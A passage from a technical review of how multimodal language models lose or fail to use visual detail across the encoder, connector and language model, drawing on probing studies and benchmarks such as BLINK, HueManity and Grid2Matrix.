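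Swapping the encoder can also change how well the language model uses the information in the vectors. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) compared two systems that were identical except that one used DINOv2 and the other SigLIP. The language model passed on DINOv2's information about object categories almost unchanged, but could process SigLIP's vectors productively. The contrast was sharper for the number, size and spread of objects, which can't be determined from captions alone. An encoder trained without captions, such as DINOv2, may therefore preserve a detail in a form that the language model can't use. This might explain why adding DINOv2 made LLaVA worse at following instructions.

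Researchers can also keep the encoder and change the component that reads its output. In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same vision encoder, on benchmarks that included the CLIP-blind pairs. LLaVA-1.5 extracted more from the images, so the encoder must retain some of the information that CLIP's matching score misses. On tasks such as object recognition, however, multimodal models score 10–15% below their own encoders, according to *Blinded by Language*.

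### Orientation, count and position

Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, tested whether encoders discard orientation. They rotated pictures, or objects within them, in one-degree steps and trained linear probes to predict the angle from the encoder's vectors. The mean error was below three degrees for CLIP, SigLIP and the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, but all four complete models they tested failed to state the angle.

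This refutes the claim that the encoders give the same vectors whichever way an object points, but it doesn't show that they represent orientation in a form that works for any scene. Gopinath and colleagues trained and tested each probe on rotations of the same picture. With 80% of the angles in the training set, a test angle was usually one degree from a training angle. For LLaVA-1.5, the probe had 589,824 values per image and only 288 training images, so it could easily fit details of that particular scene. Training a probe on some scenes and testing it on others would show whether the language model could learn a general rule.

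A harder test indicates that the vision encoder can preserve exact counts. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) showed models two views of an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks and asked how many blocks there were of each colour. An answer was correct only if every count was right. People answered correctly 93.3% of the time, while the best of sixteen models reached 7.2% and Qwen3.5-27B reached 3.0%. Training Qwen3.5-27B's language model on 800 examples, with the encoder frozen, raised its accuracy to 68.6%. Guessing could hardly produce that result, so the encoder must already have supplied enough information for most of these counts.

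At least one recent encoder also preserves position. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) trained two versions of a small language model (323 million parameters). One received vectors from a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, and the other received raw image patches after a simple linear transformation. The encoder cut the prediction loss by a quarter, from 1.349 to 1.005 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Shuffling the patches, which destroys their arrangement but not their contents, made the two versions about equal on five of six kinds of image. The encoder's advantage therefore came from the arrangement of the patches, the opposite of what we would expect if its training had erased position. The raw patches contained the same arrangement, but a model of this size couldn't use it without the encoder. The loss doesn't measure how precisely the encoder preserves position, so it may still lose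 small shifts.

### Small objects in large photographs

The strongest example of early loss is a small object in a large photograph. Suppose a pistol is 80 pixels wide in a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, and the system scales the photograph to a width of 336 pixels. The pistol is then 80 × 336 / 4,000 ≈ 6.7 pixels wide, about half the width of a 14-pixel patch, and each new pixel combines about 142 old ones. The details that distinguish the pistol from a stapler may be lost before the encoder starts, and later stages cannot recover them.

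Dividing an image into patches does not necessarily lose information. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels in three colours has 588 numbers, and CLIP's vector for it has 1,024. Probes could still recover the angle of Gopinath and colleagues' smallest rotated objects, which were 16 to 18 pixels across in pictures 500 pixels wide, or about 12 pixels after scaling to 336.

To limit the shrinking, many systems cut the photograph into tiles, encode each one separately and add a small overview of the whole picture. LLaVA-1.6 can use four tiles and an overview, which produces five sets of 576 vectors. The table shows the effect on the pistol, assuming every tile is 336 pixels wide and the connector merges no tokens.

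| Input | Width of the pistol | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One view of the whole photograph | 6.7 pixels | 576 |
| 2 × 2 tiles and an overview | 13.4 pixels | 2,880 |
| 12 × 9 tiles and an overview | 80 pixels | 62,784 |

With four tiles, the pistol is nearly one patch wide. Keeping every original pixel takes 109 times as many tokens as the single view. In a standard language model, the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the token count, so even four tiles require 25 times as many comparisons among visual tokens as the single view. Tile borders can also cut an object in two.

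Raising the input resolution helps only if the detail was too small at the lower resolution. On the CLIP-blind pairs, raising LLaVA's input from 224 to 336 pixels more than doubled the number of image tokens but improved the score only from 5.5% to 6.0%.

### Pedestrians at a distance

Road scenes test how well models perceive small objects, because a person 50 metres away appears a tenth as tall as one 5 metres away. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) introduces 9,368 questions from a driving simulator and 9,781 from street photographs, with objects 5 to 50 metres away. It tests nine models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, small enough to run in a car. The best model averaged 59.4%, compared with 84.7% for 23 volunteers and 37.0% for guessing.

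People scored 95.7% and the best small model 71.5% when asked whether any pedestrians were crossing a simulated road. The accuracy of most models fell almost linearly with distance, while people stayed accurate even at long range. None of the nine models reported a pedestrian on an empty road, so all their errors on this question were misses.

The decline with distance fits a loss of detail at or before the encoder. Theodoridis and colleagues did not try to locate the cause, but some of their results suggest a problem at a later stage. In these models the encoder processes the picture without the question, so rewording the question can't change the encoder's output. Yet DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's accuracy fell by 33.2 points when "Are there any pedestrians crossing the road?" became "Do you see any pedestrians currently crossing the road?". Qwen2.5-VL-3B almost always answered "no" to the original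 question and scored 17.3%, but it was the best of the small models at counting pedestrians in similar scenes. Many of these two models' misses must therefore arise after the encoder.

Distance also can't explain the errors about direction. On the real photographs, all nine models scored close to chance (50%) when asked which way a person was walking, even at 5 metres. Humans scored 92.0%. Probing each encoder at each distance would separate the two problems by showing whether the signal for "pedestrian" fades as people appear smaller and whether the signal for "left" is present at any distance.

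### Characters made of dots

Sometimes a model can't read a picture even when it is large and clear. For *HueManity*, Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2025) made images like those in colour-blindness tests, in which two characters differ from the background only in the colour of the dots. In May 2025 they tested nine multimodal models on 1,000 images of two-digit numbers and 1,000 of mixed letters and digits. For comparison, they trained ResNet50, an older image-recognition network, on 2,000 such images.

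| | Numbers | Letters and digits |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99.4% | 93.3% |
| ResNet50 | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4.1, the best multimodal model | 33.6% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.4% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both read every number correctly when it was plain white on black, so they could recognise the digits. Grover and colleagues suspect that the encoder, the connector and the training data contribute to the models' failures. ResNet50's success shows that the pixels contain the answer, but not whether the other models' encoders preserve it, because ResNet50 learned its own features for this task. To test that, one could freeze one of those encoders and train only a small classifier on its vectors.

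Grover and colleagues also trained a multimodal model, Gemma-3-4B, on the dot patterns, and it still scored 0%. They take this as a sign of a deeper architectural limit. However, Gemma had only 500 examples and three training passes, while ResNet50 had 2,000 examples and 30 passes. The training also reduced Gemma's accuracy on plain characters from 80% to 0%, which suggests the training itself went wrong.

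Shrinking the images from 900 pixels to 300 helped two of the models. GPT-4.1's accuracy on numbers rose from 34% to 49%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 18% to 39%, on 100 images each. Shrinking blurs the dots together, which makes each digit's shape easier to extract.

### Pictures that are easier to read when small

*SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) reported a much larger effect of this kind. Its 112 images contain words or objects that people can make out by squinting or stepping back. When asked directly, none of the eleven models recognised more than 5.4% of them. After the researchers shrank the images to 32 to 128 pixels, the models recognised 91% to 100%. The researchers attribute the failure at full size to about 1,000 nearly identical tokens that obscure the hidden shape.

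*When MLLMs miss what humans read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later found a much smaller gain from shrinking images. On 56 hidden-text images from the same benchmark, shrunk to an eighth of their size, five off-the-shelf models scored between 12.5% and 33.9%. Two human readers recovered only 35.7% on average. One possible reason Li, Cai and Wang found a larger gain is that they followed a failed question with a hint that contained the answer, so a model could succeed by agreeing.

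Peng and colleagues' main test used 1,076 images from a working moderation system, mostly profile photos with hidden text such as web addresses and slogans. They scored each transcription from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the true text. People scored 98.6, Claude Opus 5 scored 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3. Shrinking the images to 40 by 40 pixels raised Gemini's score to 44.9 but lowered Claude's to 11.1, so it isn't a dependable fix.

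To locate the fault, Peng and colleagues probed the encoder of Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 26.5 on the moderation images. On synthetic pictures, a probe detected hidden text with an AUC of up to 0.98, but the AUC for identifying the character was at most 0.72 for Chinese characters and 0.61 for Latin letters. These probes averaged all the tokens, which hides local detail. When the researchers averaged only the tokens that covered the strokes, the AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.68 for the same number of random tokens from the area around the text. The encoder's output thus showed that text was present but only weakly indicated what it said.

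They then trained parts of the model separately. With the encoder frozen, training the language model raised the score on the moderation images only from 26.5 to 29.3. With the language model frozen, training the encoder raised it to 71.1, and training both reached 88.6. The probe's AUC for Chinese characters rose from 0.72 to 0.98. The encoder was therefore the main obstacle for hidden text. The coloured blocks gave the opposite result, because the language model could learn to use what the frozen encoder supplied. Even a retrained encoder depends on what is in the pixels, and on synthetic pictures in which the strokes were largely destroyed, the fully trained model did no better than the original, within the margin of error.

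## What is lost in the connector?

A better encoder helps only if the connector passes on the details that the encoder preserves. Connectors that condense the whole image into a few tokens can lose the positions of objects. Connectors that keep a token for every patch seem to lose much less, although some measurements suggest a large loss because these connectors heavily rearrange the encoder's vectors. In one large model, retraining only the connector greatly improved several visual skills.

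### Three connector designs

The simplest common connector is a multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each patch's vector x separately. With two layers it computes

P(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and φ is a fixed curve applied to each number. *TokenPacker* (2024) and *Honeybee* (2023) both credit one-to-one connectors with preserving all the visual detail, because every patch keeps its own token. That is true of the layout, but the matrices can still shrink a direction within each vector to almost nothing.

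Other connectors merge neighbouring patches. Average pooling replaces a block of patches with their mean, so a pistol in one patch of a block of four contributes only a quarter of the mean, and the merged token no longer shows which patch contained it. Qwen2.5-VL instead joins the four patch vectors end to end, which loses nothing, but a perceptron then reduces the resulting 5,120 numbers to 3,584.

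A query-based resampler, such as the Q-Former, compresses the image further. Its basic step works like an attentive probe with several learned queries. Query j outputs the weighted sum Σ_i α_ji W x_i, where x_i is the feature vector of patch i, α_ji is the weight the query gives that patch, and W is a learned matrix. A patch that gets little weight from every query has almost no effect on the output. The output retains an object's position only if the weighted sums happen to encode it.

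The table uses the sizes that Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) give for three models in *Lost in Embeddings*.

| Model | Connector | Encoder's output | Connector's output | Total numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Perceptron for each patch | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 4 times as many |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Merges four patches | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 30% fewer |
| Idefics2 | Resampler | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 60% fewer |

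These totals limit what a connector can pass on, but fewer numbers don't necessarily mean lost detail. *DeCo* (2024) compared connectors on six tests of spatial understanding. A linear connector that kept every token averaged 56.4, average pooling 56.0, a connector built from convolutions 54.4 and a Q-Former 40.9. Pooling scored only 0.4 points below keeping every token, so having fewer tokens can't be the whole reason the Q-Former did badly.

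### What resamplers leave out

In an example from *Honeybee*, a resampler attended mainly to a man and largely missed the meals, the cups and the people behind him. A resampler could miss a pistol among the plates in the same way.

*Lost in Space* (Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues, 2024) tested two Q-Formers for spatial information. In one task, a linear probe used all the output tokens, without averaging them, to predict the coordinates of the region that a phrase describes. With BLIP-2's Q-Former frozen, the linear probe scored 30.3%, and a four-layer probe reached only 34.5%. Training the Q-Former together with the linear probe raised the score to 71.7%. For the Q-Former from InstructBLIP, a later model, the same change raised the score from 19.9% to 69.3%.

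The tokens can therefore hold positions, but the Q-Formers' original training on images and text did too little to reward this. Both Q-Formers also received the phrase, so after joint training they could keep the position of the object it named and drop the rest. A moderation model has a harder task because it must preserve anything its policy might forbid. Pantazopoulos and colleagues also found that scores fell for smaller regions and for those farther from the centre of the picture, so a small weapon near the edge is especially easy to lose. *MS-Resampler* (2026) tries to fix this weakness by adding parallel branches that each cover a different spatial range, some of them for local detail.

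### Changed neighbours and reconstruction errors

Li and colleagues tried to measure the loss in LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL in two ways. The first compares which pictures resemble each other before and after the connector. They averaged each picture's tokens into one vector and found its k nearest neighbours among the other pictures at both points. The overlap is

R(x, k) = |N_before(x, k) ∩ N_after(x, k)| / k.

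*Lost in Embeddings* measures how many of an image's nearest neighbours stay the same after the connector transforms the image representations. If six of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 0.6. The paper summarises its results as a divergence of 40–60%. On three sets of images, LLaVA and Idefics2 kept about half of the neighbours, and LLaVA's best result was 61.6%. Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly 90% of its neighbours, which is outside the summarised range.

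They then tested whether this reshuffling made it harder to find pictures of the same bird species by searching among each picture's five nearest neighbours. After the connector, the success rate fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2, but it rose from 11.7% to 26.4% for Qwen2.5-VL, which had lost the most neighbours.

The second measure is how well a network can reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. Li and colleagues trained a separate network f for each model and calculated the squared error for every patch, ‖v − f(Z)‖², where v is the patch's original vector and Z is the connector's output. The errors for individual patches show where in a picture the reconstruction fails. The average error on photographs from the COCO dataset was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL.

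In LLaVA and Idefics2, pictures with larger errors tended to get worse captions. In Idefics2, the quarter of pictures with the largest errors scored 40.8 on a measure of agreement with human captions, compared with 66.1 for the quarter with the smallest errors. Another test used photographs taken by blind people, with the region needed to answer each question marked. LLaVA was more often wrong when the error in that region was large, while errors elsewhere did not hurt its accuracy. When asked "What is the fifth number?" about one photograph, LLaVA answered 18. The correct digit was 8, and patches showing it had some of the largest errors in the picture. Idefics2's accuracy fell with errors anywhere in the picture, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear link.

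The link between reconstruction errors and wrong answers could have a cause other than information loss in the connector. Small or blurred print, for example, may be hard to reconstruct and hard for the language model to read even if the connector loses nothing. The correlations were also weak, at −0.08 for LLaVA's captions and −0.21 for Idefics2's.

The errors also depend heavily on the reconstruction network. When Li and colleagues replaced the 27-million-parameter perceptron they used to reconstruct LLaVA's vectors with a 40-million-parameter transformer, the error on one dataset rose from 0.050 to 0.237, though the connector was the same. They used transformers for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL, which makes the comparison with LLaVA unfair. They normalised the vectors, so a network that always gave the average vector should have an error of about 1. Qwen2.5-VL's error was slightly higher, at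 1.069 on all five datasets they tested, most likely because its reconstruction network failed to learn. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether an error comes from a loss in the connector or a weakness of the reconstruction network.

A small average error doesn't prove that the connector preserved a safety-relevant detail. Suppose a connector erased one of 1,024 equally variable directions and preserved the others perfectly. The average error would be about 0.001, even if the erased direction was the one that indicated a weapon.

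### Is a changed geometry a loss?

Changed neighbours don't by themselves show that information is missing. Suppose the connector multiplies each encoder vector h by an invertible matrix A, so that z = Ah. If a linear probe with weights w worked on h, a probe with weights w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw works equally well on z, because

w′ · z = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w · h.

If the connector is an invertible linear map A, a linear probe can still read every fact after the connector that it could read before, but the distances between pictures can change enough to alter which ones are nearest to each other. For example, if three pictures have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second is nearest to the first. If A multiplies the first coordinate by 10, the second picture moves to (10, 0) and the third becomes nearest to the first. Dividing that coordinate by 10 restores the original vectors.

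The neighbour measure can also miss a real loss. If another number were 0.01 for pictures that contain a pistol and 0 for all others, a connector that set it to zero would erase the information about the pistol but leave almost every neighbour in place.

Qwen2.5-VL's bird results are an example of rearrangement. By the data-processing inequality, its connector cannot have added information about the species, so it must have made the existing information easier to compare. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) reports the same effect in mPLUG-Owl, whose connector is similar to a Q-Former. Linear probes trained to recognise 708 kinds of object in greyscale pictures had low accuracy at the encoder's output and much higher accuracy right after the connector.

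Very different arrangements can also work about equally well. Developers usually train the connector on captioned images first, then train it together with the language model. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (Gröger, Ouerghemi et al., 2026) replaced the first stage with a formula that uses no captions. The formula pairs the direction in which image vectors vary most with the direction in which word vectors vary most, then pairs the directions of second-greatest variation, and so on. The pairing does not depend on what the directions mean. After the second stage, the seven models built this way reached 96% to 106% of the standard models' average score on 16 benchmarks.

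The second stage probably hides some differences, because it lets the language model adapt to any arrangement it receives. Average scores may also hide the loss of fine detail. The formula starts with only the 512 main directions of variation, and a rare object might show up mostly in the directions it leaves out. Two of the seven models did clearly worse than the standard ones, mainly on reading text and charts.

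### Where a detail may really be lost

The best evidence that a connector other than a resampler loses information comes from simulated traffic scenes. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) rendered scenes that differed in only one feature, such as the number of pedestrians or the direction a bicycle was moving. They then trained linear probes throughout six small models.

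The accuracy of probes for object counts dipped at the connector in Ovis2.5 and InternVL3.5 but recovered inside the language model. The language model receives the scene only through the connector, so the connector could not have lost the counts. For the direction of pedestrians and bicycles, probe accuracy dropped sharply at InternVL3.5's connector and did not recover, which happened in none of the other models. The connector seems to have lost this information, but the probes used averages over the left and right parts of the picture, so the connector could instead have rearranged the information in a way the probes could not detect. Retraining only InternVL3.5's connector on this task would be a good test.

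Qwen3-VL has four connectors, but Theodoridis and colleagues show results for only the main one, which feeds the encoder's final vectors to the start of the language model. The other three add vectors from earlier encoder layers to the output of the language model's first three layers. A detail missing from the main connector's output could still reach the language model through one of the others.

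*Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) tested what the additional connectors contribute by sending different versions of a picture through them. When one version showed an object in red and the other in blue, the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL never switched to the colour that came through the additional connectors alone. The original DeepStack model, which introduced this design, switched 63% of the time.

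The additional connectors mattered more when the main picture was poor. Du and colleagues blurred striped shapes in every version until both Qwen3-VL models lost 50 percentage points of accuracy in identifying the direction of the stripes. Sending the sharp picture through only the additional connectors restored 48 points in the 32-billion-parameter model and 8 in the smaller one. Researchers therefore have to test all four outputs together to show that Qwen3-VL's connectors have lost a detail.

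### Training only the connector

Retraining a connector shows whether the model can do better with the same encoder and language model. Lee and colleagues did this with the encoder of Kimi K2.6, a multimodal model, and GLM-5.2, a language model without vision. They froze both and trained only the perceptron between them, first on 131,072 conversations about images and then on 16,384 maths problems shown as pictures.

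Starting from this system, they trained the connector further on one visual skill at a time, with 1,000 examples for each. They tested it on BLINK, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14 visual tasks. One task, visual correspondence, is to find the point in one photograph that matches a marked point in another.

| Skill trained | Before | After | Change on the other 13 tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
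| Visual correspondence | 26.2% | 56.4% | +3.6 |
| Visual similarity | 57.8% | 84.4% | +5.9 |
| Art style | 53.8% | 76.9% | +2.5 |
| Semantic correspondence | 23.7% | 40.3% | +7.4 |
| Object localization | 47.5% | 63.1% | +4.1 |
| Functional correspondence | 23.8% | 33.8% | +2.6 |
| Relative reflectance | 27.6% | 35.8% | +4.8 |
| Jigsaw | 50.7% | 56.7% | −0.2 |
| Counting | 40.0% | 45.8% | +2.8 |

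The encoder produced the same vectors before and after this training. Where scores rose substantially, those vectors must already have contained the information, and the language model could use it once the connector supplied it in a suitable form. The connector processes each small area of the picture separately, so matching two points must happen in the encoder or the language model, both of which were frozen.

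We can't tell from these scores whether the original connector lost the information or passed it on in a form that the language model didn't use. Probing the connector's output before the extra training would help distinguish these possibilities. Part of the gain may also have come from the model getting used to the format or style of the questions, rather than from better perception. The tests combined each question's pictures into one image, a format that the original training had not covered, and training on one skill usually raised the score on the other 13 tasks too.

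The smaller gains are harder to interpret. The relative reflectance score rose by 8.2 points to 35.8%, still below the roughly 42% that GLM-5.2 had scored without images under a different scoring method. The score may have stayed low because the encoder lacks the information, the language model can't use it, or 1,000 examples are too few. The gain itself could be mostly chance, since the task has only about 130 questions and Lee and colleagues trained each connector once. The functional correspondence score rose by 10 points on BLINK but fell from 22.2% to 19.4% on held-out examples from the source of the training data.

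The approach also works for other kinds of input. *Projector Is All You Train* (Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff, 2026) used it to add 3D input to language models. Training only the connector gave strong results compared with training both the connector and the language model, and it left the language model's existing abilities intact.

### What GLM-5.2 receives from the connector

Lee and colleagues also examined whether the connector supplies recognisable objects or only simple features that GLM-5.2 later assembles. Their results support the first view. A linear probe separated object from background (AUC 0.96) before any processing by the language model, and from the first layer onwards the Jacobian lens distinguished dogs from cats.

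However, the connector's output doesn't resemble words. At the input, the average image token and the average text token had a cosine similarity of only 0.02. Individual image tokens were hardly closer to any word in the vocabulary than random vectors were (0.059 versus 0.057). The similarity between the two averages rose to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by the last layer. Visual information can therefore be usable many layers before it resembles language.

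To check that GLM-5.2 uses the directions the lens found, the researchers added the direction for "cat" to the image tokens of a dog. In at least 22 of 24 tests, "cat" then scored higher than "dog" as the answer. Random directions and two other controls had this effect at most once. The model still named the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases, so the change was fairly specific.

This evidence comes from a few simple cases. Lee and colleagues calculated the lens directions from 23 images, and the comparison of dogs and cats used 12 photographs and a choice between two words. With three smaller language models from the Qwen3 family, the same intervention changed at most one answer in 12, although those models also recognised the animals. Separating a dog from the grass is much easier than telling a pistol from a stapler, so the 0.96 doesn't measure how well the connector preserves information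 about small, dangerous objects.

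## Does the language model use the visual detail it receives?

The language model often fails to use the visual detail it receives. In several studies, a simple calculation could recover details from a model's visual vectors, but the model's own answers about them were close to guesses. The evidence is strongest for matching points between pictures, naming dog breeds and telling which way an arrow points. On some of these tasks, training the language model on a few thousand examples helped it use more of the detail, so the failure is partly due to its earlier training data.

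### Matching points without a trained probe

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared four models that each combined the language model Vicuna with a different encoder: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 or a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Multimodal training had changed only the connectors, so the encoders were unchanged. Fu and colleagues asked the full models questions from six visual tasks, then solved the same tasks using only the encoders' vectors.

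Five of these six direct readouts needed no training. In three of the tasks, one picture has a marked point and a second has four candidate points, labelled A to D. The readout compares the encoder's vector for the marked point with its vector for each candidate, and picks the candidate with the highest cosine similarity.

For art style, the readout compares which features tend to occur together in each picture. It compares summary vectors to find the picture that shows a different object from the rest. Only the depth task requires a trained network, which turns the vectors into a depth map.

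The table averages the scores over the four encoders. In the blind control, the same models received a blank image.

| Task | Guessing | Encoder readout | Full model | Blind control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in the same scene | 25% | 67.6% | 22.1% | 24.5% |
| Match the same part of two objects | 25% | 43.5% | 28.3% | 30.7% |
| Match parts with the same function | 25% | 33.4% | 16.3% | 15.8% |
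| Say which object is closer | 50% | 86.2% | 64.5% | 60.5% |
| Match art style | 50% | 73.1% | 50.6% | 43.8% |
| Find the different object | 25–33% | 54.3% | 31.9% | 31.0% |

On these averages, the full models scored at most seven points above the blind control. The largest gap for any one model was about ten points, for the CLIP version on art style. Fu and colleagues found similar drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoders to work with their language models. The evidence that the language model fails to use visual detail is weakest for matching parts with the same function, where SigLIP's readout scored 24.8%, no better than guessing.

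The readouts mostly worked as well after the connector, and through most of the language model's layers, as they did at the encoder, so the connector doesn't explain the drop. The result is less informative about the language model. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so a detail can persist at the image positions even if no later step uses it.

To find out which part limits performance, Fu and colleagues trained the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples per task, adjusting the same number of weights each time. Training the language model helped most on most tasks. But Lee and colleagues more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on matching points between photographs by training only the connector. Training either the language model or the connector can apparently improve the use of visual detail, and the better choice may depend on the multimodal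 model.

The comparison also favors the readout, because it receives the coordinates of the marked points, whereas the full model must first find the dots and letters in the picture. *DepthLM*, which trained models to estimate distances, identified this step of linking a question to a particular pixel as one of two bottlenecks. Dünkel et al. (2026) found that models locate an object's parts better from a written description than by matching them to a point in another picture. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, training the language model also increased its attention to the marked points. Some of the gap may therefore come from trouble finding the markers.

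Sampling error is too small to explain the largest gaps. Four of the six tasks come from BLINK, which has only about 100 examples per split and marks points inconsistently, according to *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025). With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points. Sampling error could therefore account for the difference between the full models and the blind control, but not for a gap of 45 points.

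### Dog breeds and counts

Chandhok and colleagues followed the same facts from the encoder to the written answer. Their results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 show where accuracy falls.

| Task | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Probe on the language model's output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 98.0% | 97.5% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Counting from one to four | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
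| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% |

For dog breeds, accuracy fell by about three points at the connector and by more than 60 inside the language model. A probe on the language model's output did little better than the written answer, so the model was not simply failing to express breed information that its output still contained. For birds, by contrast, InstructBLIP's final vectors often contained the species even when its written answer was wrong. A probe on those vectors identified the species 60.7% of the time, but the written answers were right only 13.0% of the time.

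Chandhok and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5's training barely connected dog breed names to pictures. Text-only language models are good at telling breeds apart in words, and the encoder separates them visually, but only 0.17% of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds. The probes, by contrast, were trained on labelled breed photographs.

On spatial relations alone, the written answers were more accurate than the probes, which used averaged vectors. *Readout Blindness* (2026) reports that frozen encoders do retain information about spatial direction that the models' own scores miss.

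### Copying a coloured grid

*Grid2Matrix* tests how much of a picture a model can write down. Each image is a square grid of coloured cells, and the model has to produce the matching grid of numbers. With three colours, GPT-5-mini copied 97.3% of grids perfectly at 6 × 6 cells and none at 9 × 9. Gemini 3 Flash copied 69.7% perfectly at 12 × 12 and none at 20 × 20, although it got 87.8% of the individual cells right.

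At 12 × 12, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B got 35.0% of cells right, barely more than the 33.3% expected from guessing. Probes on the encoders of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B got every cell right even at 32 × 32. *Grid2Matrix* calls the gap between probe and model accuracy "digital agnosia", after a brain condition in which people can see an object but not recognise it.

But the probe had a much easier task. At 32 × 32, each cell fills exactly one patch, so the probe only had to classify the colour of each patch, and it classified all 1,024 at once. The language model has to write its numbers one after another and keep its place. In both open models, errors generally increased towards the right and bottom of the grid, as we would expect if the model lost its place. Asking for the colour of a single cell would separate errors in perception from errors in transcription. A monitor that needs only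 one fact from a picture may be more accurate than these scores suggest.

The main text reports no control with shuffled labels. This omission matters less here than elsewhere because, if the colours are random, the probe can't learn which colour usually appears where, so its accuracy on new grids must come from the encoder's vectors.

The encoder also loses detail on very fine grids. At 48 × 48, the probe's accuracy was 98.8% for InternVL3.5-8B and 72.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B. At 64 × 64, it fell to 69.3% and 54.8%, respectively. The errors clustered in the same places across grid sizes.

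*Grid2Matrix* did not probe the connector's output, but an earlier paper, *Vision language models are blind* (2024), probed both the input and the output in two small models. Its probes were at least 99.47% accurate on tasks about two circles and line intersections. The connector evidently passed on enough detail to solve these tasks.

### Which way does the arrow point?

In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on diagrams of five labelled shapes joined by arrows. The model named a shape's colour correctly 95.5% of the time. On two other tasks, where guessing yields 50%, it scored only 53.9% for giving the direction of an arrow and 55.9% for judging whether a path led from A to B through another shape.

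Yoshida and colleagues then trained linear probes on individual vectors. Their first probes, trained to predict the colour of shape A, could reach 100% accuracy on some patches by predicting the colour of whatever shape was there. The researchers therefore added diagrams without shape A and labelled them "absent", so that a probe had to identify the shape first.

With this control in place, the probes could read shapes and counts from the encoder, but hardly anything about how arrows connect the shapes. Inside the language model, an arrow's direction became readable at the words in the question that named its two ends. The language model had therefore combined information from several image positions at those words, but its answers were still close to chance. By the data-processing inequality, the encoder's full output must have contained the direction, even though a linear probe could not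 read it from any single vector.

It is hard to tell how strong these signals are, because Yoshida and colleagues show the probe accuracies only in graphs and count a probe as successful if it beats guessing at all. For each layer, they also report the accuracy at the best position in the picture, which inflates the score. If 100 positions held no information about the answer and their errors were independent, the best of them would still score about 59% on 200 two-choice questions. A sharp rise in accuracy at exactly the words that name the two shapes is harder to explain by chance.

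To test whether the model uses the detail the probes found, the researchers took the positions where the probes succeeded and replaced their vectors with an average vector. They compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from replacing the same number of random positions. On questions about a shape's form, accuracy fell by an extra 55.7 points when the vectors were replaced in a late encoder layer, 52.0 at the start of the language model and 10.4 halfway through it, with no extra drop near the end. The model therefore uses this detail, and has finished taking it from the image positions before the last layers. The method can't show whether the model uses an arrow's direction, because accuracy on those questions starts near 50% and has no room to fall.

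Training the language model on 4,900 examples covering all the question types, with the encoder frozen, raised accuracy on arrow direction from 53.9% to 70.8%. Accuracy on how many arrows leave a shape rose from 40.6% to 66.0%. Since the encoder did not change, its output must already have contained enough information to support these scores.

The arrows are also like the dog breeds in that training data rarely describe them. Only 646 (0.10%) of LLaVA-1.5's 665,298 instruction examples describe an arrow's direction, according to an AI model's classification of their text.

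Encoders may differ in how well they preserve arrows. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) cites earlier evidence that CLIP's vectors may not contain enough information to classify the presence and direction of arrows. For charts, however, *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* found that the correct coordinates of data points could be decoded from the encoders it tested, even when the model answered wrongly. Giving the model those coordinates as input substantially improved its answers.

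### What the language model stores about an image

A language model can't consult the picture again while it answers. It works from stored vectors called keys and values, which it computes for every image token at every layer. When the model processes a word, it computes a query q for that word and combines the values v_j of the tokens before it:

output = Σ_j α_j v_j, with α = softmax(q · k_j / √d).

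Here k_j is the key of token j and d is the length of the key. A token's key determines how much weight it gets, and its value is what it passes on. If the image comes before the question, the image's keys and values don't depend on the question, because tokens can draw only on earlier ones.

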